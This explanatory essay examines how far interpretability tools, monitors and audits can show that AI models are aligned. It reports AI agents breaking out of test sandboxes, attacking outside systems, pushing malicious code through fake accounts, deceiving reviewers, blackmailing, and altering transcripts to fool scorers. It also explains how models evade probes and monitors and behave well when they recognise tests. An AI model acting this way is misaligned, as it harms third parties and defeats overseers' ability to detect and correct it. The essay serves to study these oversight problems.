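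He thinks many neurons that seem to mix unrelated concepts have extended one concept step by step. One neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". From a preliminary check of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, he estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job when he counts their positive and negative activations separately. He presents this as a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

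His colleagues at Goodfire made more detailed measurements in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026). When they removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in another Qwen model, its prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of what each neuron does. Using only that description, another model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

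These figures may make neurons look easier to read than they are. Distinguishing a relevant passage from random text is a fairly easy test, and by Bushnaq's argument, a 2.9% increase in loss might mean a substantial drop in ability. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a reply to Goodfire, praises the work but notes that nobody knows whether it applies to companies' unpublished architectures. The reply adds that interpretability was meant to help people anticipate harmful behaviour in unexpected situations. A description that works on ordinary text may not cover those situations.

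A neuron's output can be easier to interpret than the inputs that activate it. In a transformer, the output of a feed-forward block is

F = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + …

where aᵢ is neuron i's activation and wᵢ is a fixed vector. Each neuron therefore works like a built-in steering vector whose strength depends on the context. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found one that responds both to questions about a password-cracking tool and to questions about a Gospel. These subjects look unrelated, but the tool is called John the Ripper and the Gospel is John's. In both cases the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John". In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

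They then tried using single neurons for safety tasks, choosing the neurons partly with the Jacobian lens. The neurons usually detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They worked about as well as trained vectors for steering. Comparing a fine-tuned model's neurons with the original model's also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. Using neurons doesn't require labelled examples, so it could help an overseer in cases that people can't label correctly, but the overseer still has to know which concept to look for.

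Small groups of neurons can also explain some behaviours. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that about a hundred neurons were enough to control whether a language model made its verbs agree with their subjects. They also found that a model's computation can be described about as sparsely with neurons as with SAE features. Grammar is very different from a model's objectives, but this result weakens the argument that researchers must build new units before they can trace circuits.

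Some researchers still defend the goal of full understanding. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, argued for it in his 2025 essay on an ambitious vision for interpretability. OpenAI has also trained small models in which most of the weights are zero, so that each neuron has few connections and its circuits are easier to trace. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge some progress on models designed to be interpretable, but see no sign that the methods will become efficient enough for the most capable systems.

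*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* argues that studying mechanisms has already paid off. For example, the discovery of induction heads, attention heads that help a model continue a pattern it has seen earlier in the text, led to better designs for other kinds of language model. Most of the examples, though, improved what models could do and not anyone's ability to check their objectives. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering* estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time researchers work on this approach, so it has continued despite the changes at two companies.

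### The misreported tool result

One of Anthropic's investigations shows how evidence from the two levels can fit together. When Claude Opus 4.6 reported 491 instead of the rigged calculator's 492, the transcript alone supported at least two explanations. The model might have read the tool's result and decided to misreport it, or it might have worked out the answer beforehand and reported that, with little influence from the tool.

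The NLA explanations supported the second account. But such explanations often contain made-up details, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked this account with an attribution graph, a diagram of how strongly individual features influence one another and the output. If the model had worked out its answer in advance, features representing that answer should influence the reported number more strongly than features representing the tool's result, and in the graph they did.

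The NLA gave the researchers a specific claim to test. Someone starting from the graph would have seen many connections between features without knowing which ones were relevant to deception. The graph provided evidence that didn't depend on the wording of the NLA's explanations, but it tested only part of the interpretation. It showed which answer had more influence on the output, while the conclusion that Opus hadn't planned to deceive also depended on when words about deception appeared in those explanations.

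Researchers don't always need a circuit to check a high-level reading. When early versions of Opus 4.6 responded in other languages to English messages, the NLA's explanations led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to suspect faulty training data, and they confirmed this by finding the data. A developer can check a reading against any independent evidence that would look different if the reading were wrong.

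Knowing the mechanism matters more when a high-level edit works only some of the time. For example, changing Opus's planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse" succeeded about half the time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the plan may have most of its effect at a different layer, be spread across several tokens, or be reconstructed inaccurately. Each possibility needs a different fix, and a verbal description of the plan can't show which one is right.

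### Disagreements about facts and about time

Experiments could settle several of these disagreements. AI companies could measure whether neurons in their largest models are as readable as those in Qwen. Researchers could also trace circuits to test how often high-level readings are wrong. High-level research can proceed mostly on its own if such errors are rare and easy to catch in other ways, but an overseer will need an account of the circuits if the errors are common in the models that behave well under testing.

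It is harder to tell whether partial understanding will be enough to check a model that deliberately hides its objective. Steering worked on Sonnet 4.5, but a more capable model might recognise tests in ways that a single vector doesn't capture. Nanda and colleagues use the steering experiment as evidence about future models because they can't study those models yet.

Other disagreements are about how soon results are needed. Nanda and colleagues want their work to be useful within about ten years, and they particularly value results in the next two to five because powerful AI may arrive by then. Someone confident that powerful AI is decades away has more reason to invest in a complete theory, even if they agree with Nanda and colleagues about how promising each method is.

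Nanda and colleagues would prefer research with frequent tests even if advanced AI were 20 years away, because they think it makes faster progress. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* replies that people can rarely say in advance how the most important breakthroughs will be useful, and gives the example of Newton or Darwin trying to do so before they had their theories. The two sides disagree about how science advances, and neither has much evidence from interpretability itself.

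AI agents may also make circuit analysis much faster. They already wrote the neuron descriptions that Tigges and colleagues tested, and Cammarata wants to use large numbers of agents to run experiments on neurons. But describing the parts quickly wouldn't necessarily reveal a model's objective. Méloux and colleagues could examine every part of their tiny networks, and they still found many incompatible accounts of what the networks computed.

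## How far can inspecting internals show that a model is aligned?

Anthropic already uses its models' internals as evidence about their alignment, and most of the published examples are its own. These inspections have corrected a misleading test and helped explain particular actions. Most alignment proposals require more than this, because inspectors must be able to look for a dangerous objective, find none, and conclude that the model doesn't have one.

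### Audits before release

Steering changed the result of a behavioural test in the 2025 audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) cites the figures from the model's system card, the company's report on how it tested the model. Sonnet took the misaligned action in none of 100 scenarios built to tempt it, but it said it suspected a test in over 80% of them. Even without that suspicion, a perfect score wouldn't show that the model never misbehaves, because a model that misbehaved 3% of the time would pass all 100 independent scenarios about once in twenty attempts.

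When Anthropic's researchers steered Sonnet away from directions that seemed to represent this suspicion, it mentioned tests less often. It took the misaligned action 0 to 5% of the time with most settings, and up to 8–9% of the time with some of the directions. Random directions had neither effect, so the misbehaviour wasn't just caused by disturbing the model, though the chosen directions might have made it less careful in some other way.

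Sonnet's predecessor had misbehaved in about 11% of cases, so the new model did no worse even under the least favourable steering. Anthropic's researchers think that recognising a test mostly reminded Sonnet of its principles. If they're right, Sonnet wasn't hiding bad intentions. But a model that was hiding them would also have misbehaved more when it stopped suspecting a test, so the audit didn't show what Sonnet's goals were, only that a misbehaviour rate of 0% was too optimistic.

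Anthropic has since used natural language autoencoders (NLAs) in pre-release audits. The wrong-language replies and the misreported calculation in Opus 4.6 were already visible in its outputs, and inspecting the internals only helped to explain them. The NLA readings suggesting that the model suspected it was being tested come closer to a discovery, because on several tests it never said so.

### Investigations of the 2026 incidents

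Several models attacked real computer systems during cybersecurity tests in 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the open internet. What each model believed therefore matters, because a model that realised its target was real and carried on had a much more serious fault than one that mistook the target for part of the simulation.

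A fifth case involved Claude Mythos 5 in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which had deliberately allowed internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst run, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a software repository whose developer had no connection to the test, then used fake accounts to press for approval. When a reviewer pointed out problems, it called them an honest mistake, pretended to fix them and tried to add the code again, but nobody approved it.

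Lindsey writes that Anthropic's interpretability team has put significant effort into both investigations. Such work explains one event but doesn't rule out others.

Newer models behaved far better than Mythos 5 in follow-up tests. Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed, but AISI can't rule out that the models were cautious because they recognised an evaluation. Researchers could try to separate these explanations by steering the models to suppress that recognition and repeating the tests, as they did with Sonnet. They would again have to show that the steering hadn't changed anything else that mattered.

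As far as the published reports show, the investigators of OpenAI's largest incident did not inspect the models' internals. In July 2026, AI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped from their test environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing company. Researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI working out what had happened. They relied on about 1,300 transcripts and the message board the agents had used to coordinate. Henry searched the 91 pages METR published and the 51 OpenAI published for words such as "activation" and "interpretability" and found none.

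The transcripts were not entirely trustworthy either. The agents believed a scorer would read them, so they had done a lot of research into how to alter them. METR found small successful alterations in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, and couldn't rule out that it had missed better ones.

Investigators can usually recompute a model's activations without a recording, but they need the same model and an accurate copy of the text it processed. METR couldn't query the main model in the incident, a research model that OpenAI said was unavailable even to its own researchers. Any altered passage in the text would also have produced activations that the agent never had. A developer who wants to use internals in an investigation therefore has to preserve the model, and probably some of its activations, before anything goes wrong.

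OpenAI's researchers have used internals in other work, such as finding the "toxic persona" behind emergent misalignment. Google DeepMind's interpretability team has tested probes that detect harmful requests, but these check the user's intentions more than the model's. The team wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that most existing techniques work poorly on large models that reason at length and act over many steps in complex environments. The agents that attacked Hugging Face fit that description.

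### Monitors in production

A monitor checks a model while people are using it. Lindsey reports that Anthropic now runs monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but that the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. For now, they supplement monitors that check what a model writes and does.

Those simpler monitors can be very useful when they are running. OpenAI said that its monitor for written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face, but it wasn't running on those agents. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that people don't yet understand how well many monitoring techniques work, and that some of the most useful ones could get worse as AI develops.

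Monitoring has a large advantage over inspection before release because it doesn't require anticipating the input that would make a deceptive model misbehave. Sometimes nobody can produce that input, for example when it is the factors of RSA-2048. A monitor only has to react when the input arrives, but it must then recognise the danger before the model does something irreversible. In AISI's tests, models that had begun an attack almost never stopped on their own.

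### What a clean result is worth

Suppose that before an inspection there is a probability p that a model is dangerously misaligned. The inspectors' detector catches a fraction c of misaligned models and wrongly flags a fraction f of aligned ones. If it flags nothing, the probability that the model is misaligned becomes

p(1 − c) / [p(1 − c) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

The table uses a prior probability of 2% and a false-alarm rate of 1%.

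| Share of misaligned models that the detector catches | Probability of misalignment after a clean result | Probability of misalignment after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.1% | 66% |
| 50% | 1.0% | 50% |
| 20% | 1.6% | 29% |
| 5% | 1.9% | 9% |

If a model has a 2% chance of being misaligned, a clean result from a detector that catches 95% of misaligned models reduces that risk about twentyfold. A clean result from a detector that catches only 20% barely reduces it. An alarm from the weaker detector is still informative, because it raises the probability of misalignment to 29%.

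The inspectors see the same clean result whichever row of the table applies, so what they can conclude depends on how well they know the catch rate. Suppose they are 90% sure that their detector catches 95% of misaligned models, but think there is a 10% chance that it can't detect the relevant kind of misalignment at all. On average it then misses 14.5% of misaligned models, and a clean result leaves a 0.3% probability of misalignment, three times the figure in the table. Making the detector perfect apart from that 10% chance would only lower the probability to 0.2%. Running it again wouldn't help, because a detector that can't detect this kind of misalignment would give another clean result.

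Inspectors could try to measure the catch rate on models with known flaws. To be 95% confident that it is above 95%, they would need about 59 successes in a row. AuditBench, the largest of the auditing games, has 56 models and only 14 hidden behaviours, and agents failed to find many of them. The calculation also assumes that the test models are a representative sample of the misaligned models that developers might produce. Nobody knows how to draw such a sample, so even a long run of successes might be weak evidence that inspectors would catch a misaligned model in practice.

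### Why the catch rate is uncertain

Even a good detector will miss failures if nobody applies it in the right place. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which it thought Claude might have reached the internet, and found three cybersecurity incidents. The search had missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access and contained a fourth incident. Anthropic discovered them only in August, while collecting material for METR.

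Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and nothing else of similar severity. Finding all four is some evidence that the search works, but if every catch rate was equally likely beforehand, it still has a one-in-six chance of missing the next incident. The four known cases may also have been easier to find than any that remain.

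These searches were of text, and coverage is a bigger problem for internals because a model computes far more than it writes. Running an NLA on every token of a long transcript takes too much compute, so auditors sample tokens. If a model decided at one token to deceive someone and then carried out its plan routinely, auditors might find little evidence of the deception at the other tokens.

Groups of agents are even harder to check. Don't Worry About the Vase's *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), a commentary on the METR and Redwood investigation, reports that about 700 agents joined the attack. They set aside their own tasks, created a hierarchy and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, concluded that there are no good approaches for overseeing what such a swarm is doing and aiming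 at. Existing tools inspect one model at a time. If the plan is on a message board and each agent carries out a small part, an inspector could interpret every agent's activations correctly without seeing what the agents are doing together.

A detector applied to the right model at the right moment can also miss reasoning that doesn't use the structure the detector reads. The Jacobian lens would miss a harmful habit that bypasses the J-space, as writing fluent Spanish did. A monitor for desperation could likewise track the wrong feature, since Goel, Kauvar and Turner found that only one of several similar features led Haiku 4.5 to blackmail someone.

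What a feature represents may also depend on the text. Henry mentions a neuron in BERT that seemed to encode a single concept until researchers tried a different dataset and the pattern disappeared. He builds probes, and says he would first test whether a concept's direction stays the same when the prompt or task changes. If it doesn't, a catch rate measured in the laboratory wouldn't apply to a model in use.

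Some kinds of misalignment also remain untested. Researchers built most existing test models by planting a flaw, and the training can leave traces that a natural flaw might lack. The incidents of 2026 are useful because nobody planted them. For example, developers could check whether an activation monitor would have flagged Mythos 5 before it submitted the malicious code. But these models acted openly enough for people to find the incidents in transcripts. None of the incidents involved a model that behaves well in order to pursue a different objective later, which is the case where people would most need to inspect the internals.

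### Training against a detector

If developers train a model not to set off a detector, it may learn to evade the detector instead of changing its behaviour, so Hubinger wanted tools that withstand such training. Henry cites an experiment by Bailey and colleagues in which a probe's detection rate fell to zero. This required either access to the probe or control over the model's training, which a developer always has but an outside attacker might not.

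After a model has been trained against a detector, a clean result may only mean that the model has learned to avoid detection. The catch rate that inspectors measured before this training no longer applies, and they can't measure the new rate with the old test models, because those models haven't learned to avoid the detector.

Discarding a model that fails inspection and training another is safer than training the failed model to pass, but the advantage is limited. Suppose a training method produces a misaligned model half the time, and developers keep starting again until a model passes. If each attempt is independent and the detector catches 95% of misaligned models, the released model has a 4.8% chance of being misaligned. If the detector catches only 20%, the chance is 45%. Repeating the method doesn't make the detector less accurate, because no model is trained on its results. But developers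 rarely repeat a failed method unchanged. If they adjust the data or rewards after each failure and keep the changes that lead to a pass, they gradually select for models that pass, including misaligned ones that the detector misses.

The same thing can happen by accident. *Anthropic Risk Report*, from the blog that discussed the Hugging Face investigation, lists several training problems that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026, including that it had exposed its models' chains of thought to grading pressure. A model rewarded partly for how its reasoning looks may learn to write reasoning that looks good. This makes internals more valuable as a separate source of evidence, as long as developers keep them out of the rewards. It is also a reason for caution, since a company can apply this kind of pressure unintentionally.

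Developers could keep one detector for the final inspection and never use it in training. This should help, but if the detectors are probes that read related directions, training the model against one could still change the activations that the other depends on.

### Nanda's argument and independent checks

In 2025 Nanda published a post titled *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. In a passage quoted in Henry's *Whatever the Odds* (2026), Nanda is optimistic about using interpretability to "*demonstrate* misalignment", but says that "failure to do so tells us little". The table above shows the same asymmetry. Nanda doesn't think any current line of research, including interpretability, will produce highly reliable safeguards against superintelligence.

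He argues that interpretability is still worth pursuing because it can be one layer of defence among several, and even a layer that misses many things is useful if it catches some that the others miss. He thinks that helping with the systems that come before superintelligence would be enough to justify the investment.

His argument works arithmetically if the layers fail independently. Suppose three checks each miss half of misaligned models. If their failures are independent, all three miss only one in eight, and three clean results reduce a 2% prior probability of misalignment to about 0.3%. If all three miss the same half, the probability falls only to about 1%, the same as after a single check.

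A monitor has more chances to catch a model that acts repeatedly. If a monitor has a 20% chance of catching each harmful attempt, and the attempts are independent, it has an 89% chance of catching at least one of ten attempts. But a monitor that can't read a certain kind of plan will probably miss it all ten times, and some harms, such as a model copying its own weights to an outside computer, might require only one successful attempt.

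Internals seem to be a good source of independent evidence, because an agent that edits its transcript doesn't thereby edit its activations, but the checks share some weaknesses. Cooney and colleagues and Hollinsworth and colleagues tested lie detectors on lies that were visible in the chain of thought, so these tests can't show that a probe catches what a reader of the chain of thought would miss. Evaluation awareness is another weakness. A model that recognises a test may behave well and have no plan to misbehave at that moment. The behavioural test and the reading of its activations will then correctly show no problem during the test, even if the model would misbehave elsewhere.

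Developers can measure some of this overlap by taking the misbehaviour that one check found and seeing how much of it the others would have caught. This doesn't cover misbehaviour that all the checks miss.

### METR's review of Anthropic's case

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues in detail from this sort of evidence that the company's models are safe enough. It covers Mythos 5 and an internal model that was slightly more capable overall, as of mid-July. It considers eight ways a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe, such as sabotaging safety research or planting backdoors to help later models. Anthropic rated the overall risk from misalignment "low". The previous rating was "very low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the report.

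The argument depends heavily on the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine Anthropic's methods for overseeing them. If so, severe misalignment would probably have left evidence, and finding none is evidence against it. In the terms used above, Anthropic is claiming a high catch rate. It also cites its experience with earlier models and its alignment assessments, but both rely to some extent on the same claim, because an earlier model that successfully hid its misalignment would also have looked aligned.

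Anthropic acknowledges that the models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, that these capabilities might increase suddenly as models grow, and that evaluation awareness might be more common than it has measured. It is more confident in its assessment of misalignment that affects most of a model's behaviour than of misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, because it has fewer chances to notice the second kind. It had not yet reviewed the transcripts of the AISI incident when it published the report.

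In October, three METR researchers reviewed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Their best guess agreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher level of risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

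Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, though METR says that Anthropic made no redactions and that no conclusions changed. Reading the report is enough to judge whether its argument is coherent, but it doesn't show what an independent examination of the models would have found.

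METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict in May on a different part of Anthropic's previous risk report, which concerned AI that automates research. It agreed that the risk was very low, but found the report's evidence inadequate and relied partly on its own evaluations. In both cases, METR accepted the conclusion for reasons other than those Anthropic had emphasised.

Evidence from internals would be most useful for supporting the claim about covert capabilities, because it could show whether a model was hiding something that didn't appear in its outputs. With current tools, it can support that claim only modestly. METR's agreement rests instead on what the models can't yet do, and that support weakens as models become more capable. A successor to Mythos 5 with the same clean readings would therefore justify less confidence than Mythos 5 did.
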